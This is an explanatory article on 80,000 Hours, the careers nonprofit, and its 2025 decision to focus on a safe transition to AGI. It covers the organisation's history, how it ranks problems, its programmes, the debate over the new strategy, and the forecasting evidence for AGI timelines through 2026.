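# 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision to focus on the transition to AGI

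## What was 80,000 Hours before 2025?

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that offers free research and advice to people who want to do good through their work. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Until then it had covered many global problems, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming, though it had ranked risks from AI above all of them since 2016. The announcement was a sharper break for some parts of the organisation than for others.

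### Origins and purpose

Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. By the organisation's own account, both were about to graduate from Oxford and couldn't find career advice that compared jobs by how much good they did. They presented some early ideas in a lecture that February. Several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, and several asked the pair to start an organisation. It had a full-time team by 2012.

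The organisation grew up alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and became one of the most common routes into the movement. According to the entry *80,000 Hours* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the early advice strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. From about 2015, the staff shifted the emphasis to direct work, especially in research, advocacy and policy.

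Effective altruists call a problem area that one can work on a "cause". 80,000 Hours describes its goal as cause-impartial, meaning that it will back whichever cause seems to do the most good, with no prior commitment to any. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced the new strategy on the EA Forum, Arden Koehler, who leads its website team, gave cause-impartiality as a reason for putting AI first, while a commenter named Rockwell wrote that the label had never fitted the organisation. They were probably using the term in different senses. An adviser who starts with no favourite cause, follows the evidence to a single one and recommends it to nearly everybody is impartial in 80,000 Hours' sense, but is not even-handed between causes.

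### How it ranks problems

The staff compare causes on three factors: scale, neglectedness and solvability (EA writers often say "tractability" for the last). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each a definition that allows for numbers. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people and dollars already go into it, and it matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so that each further worker usually achieves less. With suitable units the three multiply together into the quantity a person choosing a career would like to know:

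good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra person)

The scores are logarithmic because causes differ so widely. Two more points on any factor mean ten times as much impact, so adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

Over the years, this way of thinking greatly changed the organisation's priorities. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the founders started with global poverty, where they thought a given effort could do 100 times as much good as work on social issues in rich countries. They then looked at factory farming, which affects vastly more creatures and receives about a thousandth of the funding of global health. Next they considered future generations, who can't vote or buy anything and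 may greatly outnumber everyone now alive.

That last step is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This view leads people to focus on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The usual example compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only the present generation, but far worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards, because civilisation may recover from the first.

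An early profile of AI risk by Robert Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, shows how the scoring worked. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%, which earned 15 points out of 16 for scale. About $10 million a year went into the problem (8 out of 12 for neglectedness), and he thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% (4 out of 8 for solvability). The scoring guide treats $10 million a year as equivalent to about 100 full-time staff, so doubling the effort would mean adding another 100 people. If the risk is 3%, a rough midpoint, they would remove a hundredth of it, and each person would account for about three chances in a million of averting the catastrophe. Even that small chance has a large expected value, because an existential catastrophe would destroy so much.

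Two of those three inputs are judgement calls, and 80,000 Hours advises readers to trust the comparisons between problems more than the absolute figures. But comparing AI with global health also requires a judgement about how much reducing extinction risk matters relative to relieving present suffering. In the scoring guide, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction counts as much as ending extreme poverty. A person who gives little weight to future generations would value that cut less, which would shrink AI's lead.

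Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that 80,000 Hours' 2016 ranking of ten areas put AI risk first and, on its own assumptions, scored it over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. The organisation still stayed broad for nine more years, partly because of personal fit. Abigail Hoskin, one of its career advisers, wrote in a 2023 Q&A that differences in how well a field suits people are often larger than differences between the problems. Someone who would be a first-rate biosecurity researcher but a mediocre AI researcher may do more good in biosecurity.

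In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That term is defined by AI's effects on society, whereas AGI is defined by what the system can do. Niel Bowerman, chief executive of 80,000 Hours since 2024, says the staff mainly use a definition of "competent AGI" from researchers at Google DeepMind. It describes a system at least as good as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Bowerman added that AI might become strategically important before it met that standard, for instance by automating AI research.

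### The programmes

By 2024 the organisation ran five main services, all free to the people it advised. The figures come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| Programme | What it offers | Volume in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | A career guide, "problem profiles" that assess one global problem each, and reviews of career paths | 6.6 million visits |
| Podcast | Long interviews with experts on pressing problems | 45 interviews, about 375,000 hours of listening |
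| Advising | One-on-one calls about career plans, with introductions to people in the field | 1,317 calls, 9,444 applications |
| Job board | A selected list of vacancies | 5,498 vacancies, about 960,000 clicks |
| Headhunting | Lists of promising candidates for employers | 129 searches, 3,960 names sent |

A marketing team brought people to these services through advertisements, sponsored YouTube videos and free books, at a cost of about $3 million in 2024. An article can serve a million readers, but Hoskin estimated that each advisee takes about two and a quarter hours of an adviser's time, including preparation and follow-up. Advisers therefore had to choose whom to speak to long before anyone proposed a change of strategy.

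### How far AI already led

In 2020, 80,000 Hours explained on the EA Forum what it would and would not cover. It planned to devote more than half of its effort to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had a realistic chance of entering one of its "priority paths", such as AI policy. About 30% would go to other ways of tackling its priority problems, and 20% to everything else. AI was one of those priority problems, along with pandemics, nuclear security, extreme climate risks, global priorities research, better institutional decision-making and building the EA movement. Global health and factory farming were not priority problems, and the staff did not plan to write new detailed articles about either.

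Complaints that 80,000 Hours is too narrow are just as old. In a comment on the 2020 post, a former community organiser writing as weeatquince recalled someone who had feigned great interest in AI to get career coaching, and described feeling that an 80,000 Hours adviser had a hidden agenda to steer the conversation toward AI. Todd replied that broader coverage would shift effort to areas where the staff expected far less impact, and that it would be better for people who prioritise global poverty to provide career advice on it. Todd conceded that the organisation had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was.

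Of 80,000 Hours' programmes, headhunting focused most on AI. Bowerman said this was because the team had few staff, so it searched for candidates where it thought the need was greatest. The programme ran from 2018 until January 2021, when managers paused it because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money. They restarted it in 2023. 80,000 Hours says this was partly because it had a larger network of potential candidates, there were more openings in AI safety, policy and security, and it increasingly believed that transformative AI might come soon, which made quick results more valuable. Two years before the announcement, then, expectations about when transformative AI would arrive were already influencing at least this part of the organisation's work.

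Advising leaned the same way but allowed more exceptions. For some years, the advisers had accepted applicants partly for their interest in the top-ranked problems, especially AI. Hoskin acknowledged that advisers were more likely to point people toward AI safety than away from it, and said they knew the most about AI safety, policy, biosecurity, global priorities research and EA community building. But after discussing the top causes, advisers would defer to what the person wanted to do, because they thought few people keep up work that does not interest them.

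The job board, podcast and website still covered a broad range of problems. In 2020 the job board's staff spent about a fifth of their time on problems outside the priority list, and they posted many vacancies in global health and animal welfare. In the two years before the announcement, about 40% of the podcast's main feed was about AI, and the rest covered other topics. New visitors to the website went first to the career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing work and leaves readers to weigh causes for themselves.

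In 2019 the web team tried to sharpen its message by setting the guide aside for a series on "key ideas", which it expected to be more accurate and to appeal more to the readers it most wanted. But readers still found the old guide useful. Koehler wrote in comments under 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022 that the team might have underrated it, and a second edition came out in 2023. The problem rankings also had not moved steadily toward AI. One critic of the 2025 decision, zdgroff, pointed out that the staff had recently given more prominence to factory farming and to war between great powers.

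80,000 Hours explained in the announcement that covering many causes also takes more away from AI work in some programmes than in others. Listing a vacancy at a malaria charity barely affects the search for AI vacancies, but writing an article about malaria takes time that could have gone into one about AI. A decision to concentrate on AI would therefore most affect new articles and interviews, which had stayed varied the longest, and would change little in headhunting.

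### Leadership, money and independence

The new strategy followed a period of unsettled leadership. In May 2022, Howie Lempel took over as chief executive from Todd, who had done the job for ten years (80,000 Hours, 2022). That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. This was embarrassing for 80,000 Hours in particular because, as *Our mistakes* records, its website had held up Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, as a positive example of earning to give. The collapse also led Lempel to leave to become interim head of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the umbrella group of which 80,000 Hours was then a project. Brenton Mayer stood in as chief executive.

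Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return, and Bowerman was appointed in January 2024. Wiblin (2024) wrote *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* on behalf of a selection committee that included MacAskill, and said its members expected Bowerman to help shift the strategy to keep up with world events. The interim years had made ambitious long-term plans difficult, by the organisation's own account, and its managers had the stability to work out a strategic focus only from early 2024. So the refocus came when it did partly because a long vacancy had ended, as well as because of news about AI.

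Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours grew from 14.7 full-time equivalents in 2020 to 36.8 in 2024 by its own count, which includes contractors and its share of Effective Ventures' operations staff. Its annual costs rose from $3.15 million to $10.38 million over the same period. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The foundation also created the first version of the framework of scale, neglectedness and solvability. In 2016, the Karnofsky post announced that the foundation planned to make AI risk one of its major priorities, and 80,000 Hours ranked the problem first the same year. Because of these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than agreement between independent organisations would be.

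80,000 Hours separated from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025, twelve days after announcing its new strategy. The separation had been planned since December 2023. Two British entities, each with its own board, replaced the old arrangement. 80,000 Hours Limited runs the programmes, and the 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

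## What did it announce in March 2025?

Bowerman and 80,000 Hours jointly posted the announcement on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025. They opened with the decision to put new effort into "helping people work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI" and to keep the organisation's existing content online, including more than a decade of articles and interviews. The staff called the new effort "proactive", so the decision covered only what they would write, record and search for from then on.

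80,000 Hours said it was making the change because AGI by 2030 seemed plausible, few people were working on the risks, and governments had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern the technology. Many of its staff already considered AI risk their most important problem. It expected that making this focus the official strategy would help its separate teams coordinate and choose between opportunities, and that it would need to move faster as an organisation to keep up with events.

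### The goals for 2025

| Goal | Planned actions |
|---|---|
| Develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them | Put more capacity into studying transformative AI, its changing risks and how to make it go well |
| Communicate why and how people can help | Produce and promote guides to AI's possible effects; use the podcast and a new video programme to explain key debates and correct misconceptions |
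| Connect users with opportunities to reduce the risks | Expand headhunting, approach promising people directly, and draw more attention to high-impact roles on the job board |
| Foster an internal culture that supports the other goals | Move quickly, automate where possible and add capacity, especially for producing content |

The staff wrote that they had made this plan to keep themselves accountable, but an outsider would struggle to use it that way. No goal has a target number, and most of the actions are increases in effort, so the organisation could have carried them all out without showing that more people had taken useful jobs. Two weeks later, after readers asked what would change, Bowerman posted more specific plans for each programme in a comment.

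80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years but still needed deeper views about it. The staff admitted that they lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and gave this as their reason for cutting back on everything else. The goals applied only to 2025, but the staff meant the strategy to last for the foreseeable future and said it would take a lot to make them change it.

### What would stop and what would continue

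80,000 Hours told readers to assume that it would publish no new articles unrelated to making AGI go well. It would also do little or no research into careers in other causes, and less general EA community building. The staff accepted that this would leave those areas more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers organisation for the parts of biosecurity or nuclear security that don't overlap with AI.

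Older articles and episodes would stay available, though perhaps less prominently. The job board would still carry vacancies in other causes if they met a higher bar, and the career guide would remain. 80,000 Hours has kept its older material up so far. In September 2026, the menu on its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still linked to profiles of factory farming, global health and climate change. Without new research, though, its career advice on global health will slowly go out of date.

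### The test for new work

To decide what else to produce, the staff would judge each idea by how far it would help AI "go better", and not by how closely its subject was tied to AI. An article about getting hired by a company that makes AI marketing tools would be entirely about AI but would probably do nothing to reduce the risks, while an article about running a government agency in an emergency might help without ever mentioning AI. Because staff time is short, a new article also has to do more good than the best AI article the same person could have written instead.

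In the comments, 80,000 Hours staff discussed what counts as "better". Cody Fenwick said they talk about making AGI "go well" partly because they worry about the lasting entrenchment of harmful values, as well as about extinction and humans losing control. Jess Binksmith confirmed that their definition of impact includes nonhuman sentient beings. An article on how advanced AI might entrench factory farming could therefore reasonably qualify.

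Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that the phrase presupposes that AGI can go well, and wanted 80,000 Hours to call for shutting down AGI development. Koehler replied that work on how a pause could succeed would fit the new focus. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop developing it.

Biosecurity work fits the new focus most clearly when it addresses AI-enabled bioweapons, which the staff named as in scope. An AI system could help someone design a pathogen, so this work reduces one of the main harms that AI could cause. Ordinary pandemic preparedness fits less clearly. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours left careers advice on it to other organisations, but a day later Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, wrote that the board would interpret the new focus broadly enough to include biosecurity, nuclear security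 and even work on the EA community itself. The two positions are compatible, because listing a vacancy takes the staff far less time than writing an article, and a job can be listed with a weaker link to AI.

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, and biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. 80,000 Hours had recently updated its material on them because, Fenwick said, the risk seemed especially pressing. The announcement gave that update as an example of a judgement call about which changes are worth making even when they aren't directly about AI. Any argument that such work makes AI go better has to be indirect. For example, AI might speed up the research needed to build the bacteria, or a biological disaster might cripple the governments that should be overseeing AI. Fenwick offered a looser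 standard, under which other work is in scope if it has a key role in the risks surrounding a world with rapidly advancing AI. Mirror bacteria and nuclear war both meet that standard fairly easily, so it does little to narrow the subject.

The staff were also unsure about podcast guests who might attract a large audience. Some listeners might come for another topic and stay for the episodes on AI. But this reasoning could justify almost any popular guest, and nobody said how large the audience would need to be. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, said that episodes on other subjects would become rarer but would not stop.

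80,000 Hours had already decided to go ahead with publishing its career guide as a book, which it was under contract to do. The text was nearly ready, so abandoning it would have saved little work, and the staff expected the book to help them reach more people and to teach readers to think about the impact of their careers. By 2026 the book had moved closer to the new strategy, and 80,000 Hours was describing it as a completely revised edition by Todd, with a big new section on AI.

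### How large a change was it?

The staff wrote that, at the broadest level, the decision wasn't "that big a change". They would still help people do good through their careers, choose their priorities impartially and rank AI risk first. But they also said they wanted the decision to cause "real change", with a significant shift in the organisation's priorities and culture.

The size of the change depends on what a person wanted from 80,000 Hours. Someone who shared its aims could see it as pursuing the same purpose with more urgency, but someone looking for new advice on careers in global health had lost a service. Rockwell wrote that the organisation that had existed "even just yesterday" would be gone. Fenwick, for 80,000 Hours, replied that the break seemed less clear, since AI had been the top priority for years. Another commenter, Jakob Lohmar, would have preferred the staff to present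 the news as a change in their beliefs about which careers do the most good, but that would have been only partly accurate. AI was still their top-ranked problem, but they had come to expect AGI sooner and had decided to stop dividing their effort.

The announcement conceded that the strategy had downsides and that the organisation was "taking a bet". NickLaing, a commenter who felt that it sidelined many people's work, thought this acknowledgement was too little. Bowerman apologised for the hurt it had caused. Koehler, who had reviewed the draft mainly for clarity and brevity, wished it had shown more of the thinking behind the trade-offs.

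The staff also wrote that they did not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. This is consistent with their claim that "most of the very best ways" to have an impact now involve AGI, because some readers may be badly suited to those jobs or unable to get one. They asked people in every cause to consider whether their plans still made sense if transformative AI came soon, for instance by favouring projects that pay off earlier. When a commenter called huw wrote that AI safety work would "totally fry my nerves", Koehler said that this sort of problem was one reason not to recommend the field to everybody. Todd said in a May 2026 podcast with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, so they needn't both plan around the earliest date for AGI.

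### The version for the website

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published a second version of the announcement on its own site, titled *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The decision, goals and test are the same as in the Forum post. The staff replaced the post's short list of evidence for AGI by 2030 with a link to a new article on the subject, and in early 2026 they changed the date from 2030 to "within the next decade".

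80,000 Hours rewrote the passage on effective altruism (EA) more heavily for its website. On the Forum, the staff had asked "Are EA values still important?" and answered "Yes!", adding that they had used those values to reach this decision. On the website, they asked "Does this represent a change in values?" and answered "No — not at all." They described their core values, such as impartiality and open truth-seeking, as "deeply informed by" the principles of effective altruism. They also changed "EA-style ideas" to "our core ideas" and cut a paragraph thanking people in EA for pressing them on whether their plans matched their beliefs about timelines.

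The difference in readership explains these edits at least as well as a wish to keep some distance from the movement. Most visitors to the website don't belong to the EA community and would have no reason to ask whether its values had survived. One commenter on the Forum had noted that many organisations were distancing themselves from EA to protect their reputations, but Binksmith told the commenter that 80,000 Hours planned no change in its public relationship with EA.

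### The strategy in 2026

In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, from May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it still focuses on AI, specifically on "existential-scale issues stemming from the creation of advanced AI", which it considers the most pressing problems in the world by a considerable margin. Its examples are AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. 80,000 Hours has called the last of these both "AI-enabled bioattacks" and "AI-enabled biorisks", a wider term that can include accidents.

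80,000 Hours has replaced the four goals with two tasks: explaining why and how to work on making advanced AI go well, and helping people into jobs where they can do so. Developing better views and keeping an AI-focused culture are now listed under how the staff work. Read literally, the new wording is narrower than some of what the staff said in 2025. For example, it covers nuclear security, which Barnes had counted as in scope, only where advanced AI adds to the danger.

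The reasons have changed little. The staff estimate that only a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues, and think that laws and institutions for AI can still be influenced. They expect AI that can do most economically valuable mental work "likely by 2040", and perhaps much sooner. In a footnote, they explain that they chose a cautious date to avoid constantly revising the page, and warn readers not to take it as their current forecast.

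80,000 Hours now calls itself "cause-neutral" instead of "cause-impartial", but means the same thing. It considers itself part of the EA "ecosystem" but aims to act on its own views and reach a much wider public. Its target age range is 18 to 45, widened from 20 to 35 in the 2020 plan. The staff also count the AI language models that serve those readers as part of their audience.

Some of its recent material is for people who won't change jobs. On 25 November 2026, Wiblin (2026) acknowledged in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people can't move into AI work full time, and proposed seven projects they could do instead. Wiblin argued that large majorities already want companies to develop AI more carefully, and that governments would act if voters made this one of their main concerns.

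## Why did it expect AGI soon, and has that view held up?

80,000 Hours based its refocus on a cautious claim, that AGI by 2030 was "plausible" but "far from guaranteed". It gave no probability. In June 2025, it told its newsletter subscribers there was "a good chance" that AGI would not be here by 2030 (80,000 Hours, 2025). To refute the organisation, a critic would therefore have to show that the chance of AGI by 2030 is too small to plan around, not just that AGI will probably arrive later. Whether that chance justifies dropping other causes is a separate question.

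Forecast timelines for AGI lengthened in late 2025 and shortened again during 2026. AI has improved at least as fast as the staff expected, and much faster in mathematics. But it is still poor at long, ill-defined work, and much of the remaining disagreement about timelines is over how soon that will change.

### The evidence in the announcement

The staff said they weren't trying to defend the claim fully in the announcement. In support of it, they cited a forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions; an analysis of the limits to AI scaling by the research group Epoch AI; the views of insiders at AI companies; and a report by the research group Convergence Analysis.

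These sources support different parts of the claim. Epoch's analysis is mainly about whether companies can keep increasing the computing power they use to train AI. If they can, AI will probably keep improving, but not necessarily enough to reach AGI. The Convergence report reviewed the arguments for and against short timelines. Its author, Zershaaneh Qureshi, was about to join 80,000 Hours, so it was not quite an outside opinion.

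Leaders of the AI companies had recently become much more confident that AGI was close. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company now knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful capabilities" within two or three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had gone from "as soon as 10 years" the previous autumn to "probably 3–5 years away". These people see new systems before the public does, but their predictions also help them raise money. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030*, Ben Todd's article on the EA Forum, complained that Amodei had given much the same two-to-three-year estimate 20 months earlier, and compared this with Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars. Todd also thought the chief executives were too optimistic. Their change of mind is some evidence of an important development inside the companies, but I would put little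 weight on their dates.

### Did the Metaculus question measure AGI?

David Mathers, a commenter who admired the staff for doing what they thought was right, objected strongly to their use of a Metaculus question about AGI. Although the question's title mentions AGI, a system can meet its conditions by passing a couple of tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car, and imitating a person in conversation. Mathers pointed out that none of these tasks takes days or weeks, and that none tests whether a system can learn new tasks as quickly as a human. Long tasks and fast learning were two of the main weaknesses of AI at the time, so a system might satisfy the question and still be unable to replace an office worker.

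Bowerman agreed that the Metaculus question was "a mediocre proxy". The staff had included it mainly to show how far their views and others' had shifted in a few years. Bowerman then posted two footnotes that the staff had cut from the announcement for brevity. One gave the internal definition, "competent AGI", which requires performance at the level of the median skilled adult. According to the other, the Metaculus question requires robotics, unlike the internal definition, and leaves out long-term planning, but it was the closest public proxy Bowerman had found.

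These two mismatches mean the Metaculus date could be too early or too late, and nobody knows by how much. A company could meet the conditions with a system that can't hold down a job, or it could build one that does every office job but fails the conditions because it has no robot to assemble the car. Mathers found the reply reassuring. When another commenter asked for a better forecast to cite, Mathers didn't know of one. Bowerman suggested Qureshi's work at Convergence Analysis but hadn't read it.

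The organisation's own definitions vary too. In March 2025, Todd described AGI roughly as AI that matches people at most knowledge work. By October 2026, he defined it as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks *better* than humans. That is a far higher standard than matching the median skilled adult, which on some readings AI has already partly met. For example, OpenAI built a set of tasks called GDPval with experienced people from 44 professions. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human professional's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though the graders were AI systems and the tasks were well specified. But people who agree about what current systems can do could still use the internal definition to argue that AGI has nearly arrived, or Todd's 2026 definition to argue that it is years away.

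### What other forecasters thought

The day after the announcement, Todd (2025) published *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, which compared several groups of forecasters and found a drawback in each.

| Group | Forecast for AGI | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 | Their answers about automating particular tasks seem inconsistent |
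| Metaculus forecasters | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | The definition mixes robotic and mental abilities |
| Superforecasters, in 2022 | 25% by 2047 | They specialise in near-term questions |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | About 28% by 2030 | They chose to focus on AI, so may be unusually inclined to expect it soon |

Todd concluded that experts saw AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, and that many expected it much later. That is enough to call AGI before 2030 "plausible", but a reader who trusted superforecasters most would have reached a much lower probability than one who trusted Metaculus.

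A commenter called Maxtandy made roughly this argument on the Forum, citing the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In that 2022 project, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Maxtandy thought the results made wildly transformative outcomes look unlikely in the short or medium term. Cody Fenwick replied that the experts' median date for advanced AI had been 2046 and the superforecasters' 2060, and that both groups had expected fast progress. As Fenwick understood it, the tournament had used the same definition of advanced AI as Metaculus, where the forecast moved from around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 to 2030 by March 2025. Fenwick also noted that Metaculus had more than 1,500 forecasters on the question, compared with about 30 superforecasters in the tournament.

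The dates of the forecasts are the strongest part of this reply. In 2022 the superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd were only a few years apart, so most of the later gap came from three more years of evidence, and there is little reason to prefer the old figure. The number of forecasters matters much less, because a thousand people who read the same news and one another's forecasts don't have a thousand independent opinions, and superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy. The Metaculus date also moved by more than 25 years in just three years. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may well have warranted a large change, but a forecast that can move so far was never very firmly grounded, which should worry anyone relying on it.

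Maxtandy accepted some of this, but then argued that if the superforecasters had already expected fast progress and still thought extinction unlikely, even faster progress should raise their estimate of the risk only somewhat. Fenwick's figures are about when AGI will arrive, so they aren't a response to this argument.

### The argument from trends

Todd preferred to look at what drives AI progress and ask whether it will continue. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Todd published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, gives the fullest version of this argument and identifies four main drivers.

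The oldest driver of AI progress is pretraining, in which a company feeds a neural network trillions of pieces of data, mostly text, and repeatedly adjusts it to predict them better. The computing power used in training has grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have also roughly tripled what each unit of computation can achieve each year, so "effective" computation grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 250,000-fold in five years. Todd calculated that a company could train a model around 2028 with 300,000 times the effective computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The step from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs, to GPT-4 was about the same size. Such a model might cost $10 billion to train, which Google, Microsoft and Meta could each pay out of their annual profits.

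The second driver, a form of reinforcement learning, was new in 2024 and did the most to change people's minds. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles, have it write out its reasoning, and adjust it to do more of whatever led to correct answers. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer. OpenAI trained o1 with this method, and in late 2024 it scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs. The method could also be scaled up much further, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of its R1 model, and larger companies could afford a thousand times as much.

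Models can also do better by thinking for longer. GPT-4o, a 2024 version of GPT-4, could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute before it made too many mistakes, and o1 for about an hour. Todd pointed out that somebody with an important enough problem could therefore pay 100,000 times the usual price to get an answer two years sooner.

Finally, developers build agents, which are models given memory and tools so they can carry out a long series of steps towards a goal. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about one time in eight, but at 99% per step it will succeed about four times in five. Agents can therefore become useful quite suddenly after seeming useless for years.

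The evaluation group METR measures the combined result as a "time horizon", the length of task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds and GPT-4 a few minutes. The time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. In 2025, Todd extrapolated it to projects of several weeks by 2028. The October 2026 version uses a stricter standard of 80% success, at which the best models manage about three hours, and still reaches tasks of about a month in 2028. This fits a four-month doubling time, because a working month is about 50 times as long as three hours, and an increase of that size takes a little under six doublings, or about two years.

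Todd's argument doesn't require such a system to meet any definition of AGI. If millions of copies could each do a month's work in machine learning, they might speed up AI research, and the improved AI could speed it up further. Todd thinks this feedback loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.

### Why 2030 in particular?

All of these drivers depend on inputs that can't keep growing at recent rates. Todd expects limits to start slowing that growth between about 2028 and 2032, and the argument's timeline is based on that period.

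People most often mention money as the limit on computing power for AI, but Todd thinks the supply of chips is a tighter one. Training runs a hundred times larger than the largest that companies can afford in 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, but AI might be earning that much by then. AI companies have been taking over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones, and they now use around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, they will have to wait for new factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it may be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30% more efficient each year, computing power for AI would grow by roughly 50% a year, instead of tripling or more.

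Electricity is another constraint. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would need 40%. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that many times. If growth in both computing power and staff slowed sharply, Todd estimates that progress that would have taken two years could take five to seven.

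The chance of reaching AGI is therefore highest while the inputs are growing fastest. If AI can't do much of its own research by the early 2030s, the chance in each later year falls, which makes the years to 2032 unusually informative. Someone who expects AGI in, say, 2045 can still agree with nearly everything in Todd's account of the inputs.

The weakest step in the argument is extrapolating from the tasks on which AI has improved fastest to the rest of human work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can quickly check the answer. Most jobs include a lot of work that nobody can check quickly, such as deciding what to build or dealing with colleagues. Todd considers this the best case against short timelines. He gives the example of a software engineer whose job is half coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the engineer's overall output only roughly doubles, because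 the other half takes as long as before.

### Longer forecasts in late 2025

During 2025 this weak step began to look like a serious problem. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin (2026) explained why many people in the field had pushed their forecasts back.

Training on mathematics and code mostly didn't make models better at other tasks, though many had hoped it would improve them at everything, as earlier training to follow instructions had. The new models reasoned far better but still couldn't reliably book a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from giving them more time to think. That gain looked like a one-off, because a company could go from almost no thinking time to a minute fairly cheaply, but the world didn't have enough chips to go on to ten minutes or a hundred for ordinary questions.

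Reinforcement learning also took a lot of computing power. The model has to produce a long attempt at a problem, often hundreds of pages, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. Older doubts also came back. AI models don't build up skill on the job as a new employee does, and much of AI research involves work other than writing code. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, had not accounted for research getting harder over time. Including this moved its forecast one to two years later.

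On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Wiblin thought this fairly reflected the mood, which had shifted by only a couple of years. He would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 if there were some surprising breakthroughs, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030.

At about the same time, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" on its strategy page to "within the next decade". In a footnote, it explained that its staff still considered 2030 plausible but now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They gave neither period more than a 50% chance. But in July 2026, the organisation's introduction to the subject, *Why AGI could be here soon*, still had a section headed "Why AGI could be here by 2030".

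### The evidence of 2026

Wiblin later called the January episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". In December, programmers had started to find that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial projects on its own. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, such as learning on the job; more training had simply made mistakes rare enough for long tasks to work.

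In July, Wiblin reviewed the new evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and withdrew part of the earlier argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that the cost of using AI for METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks grew longer. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. Wiblin no longer expected the cost of thinking time to hold AI back much in the next few years.

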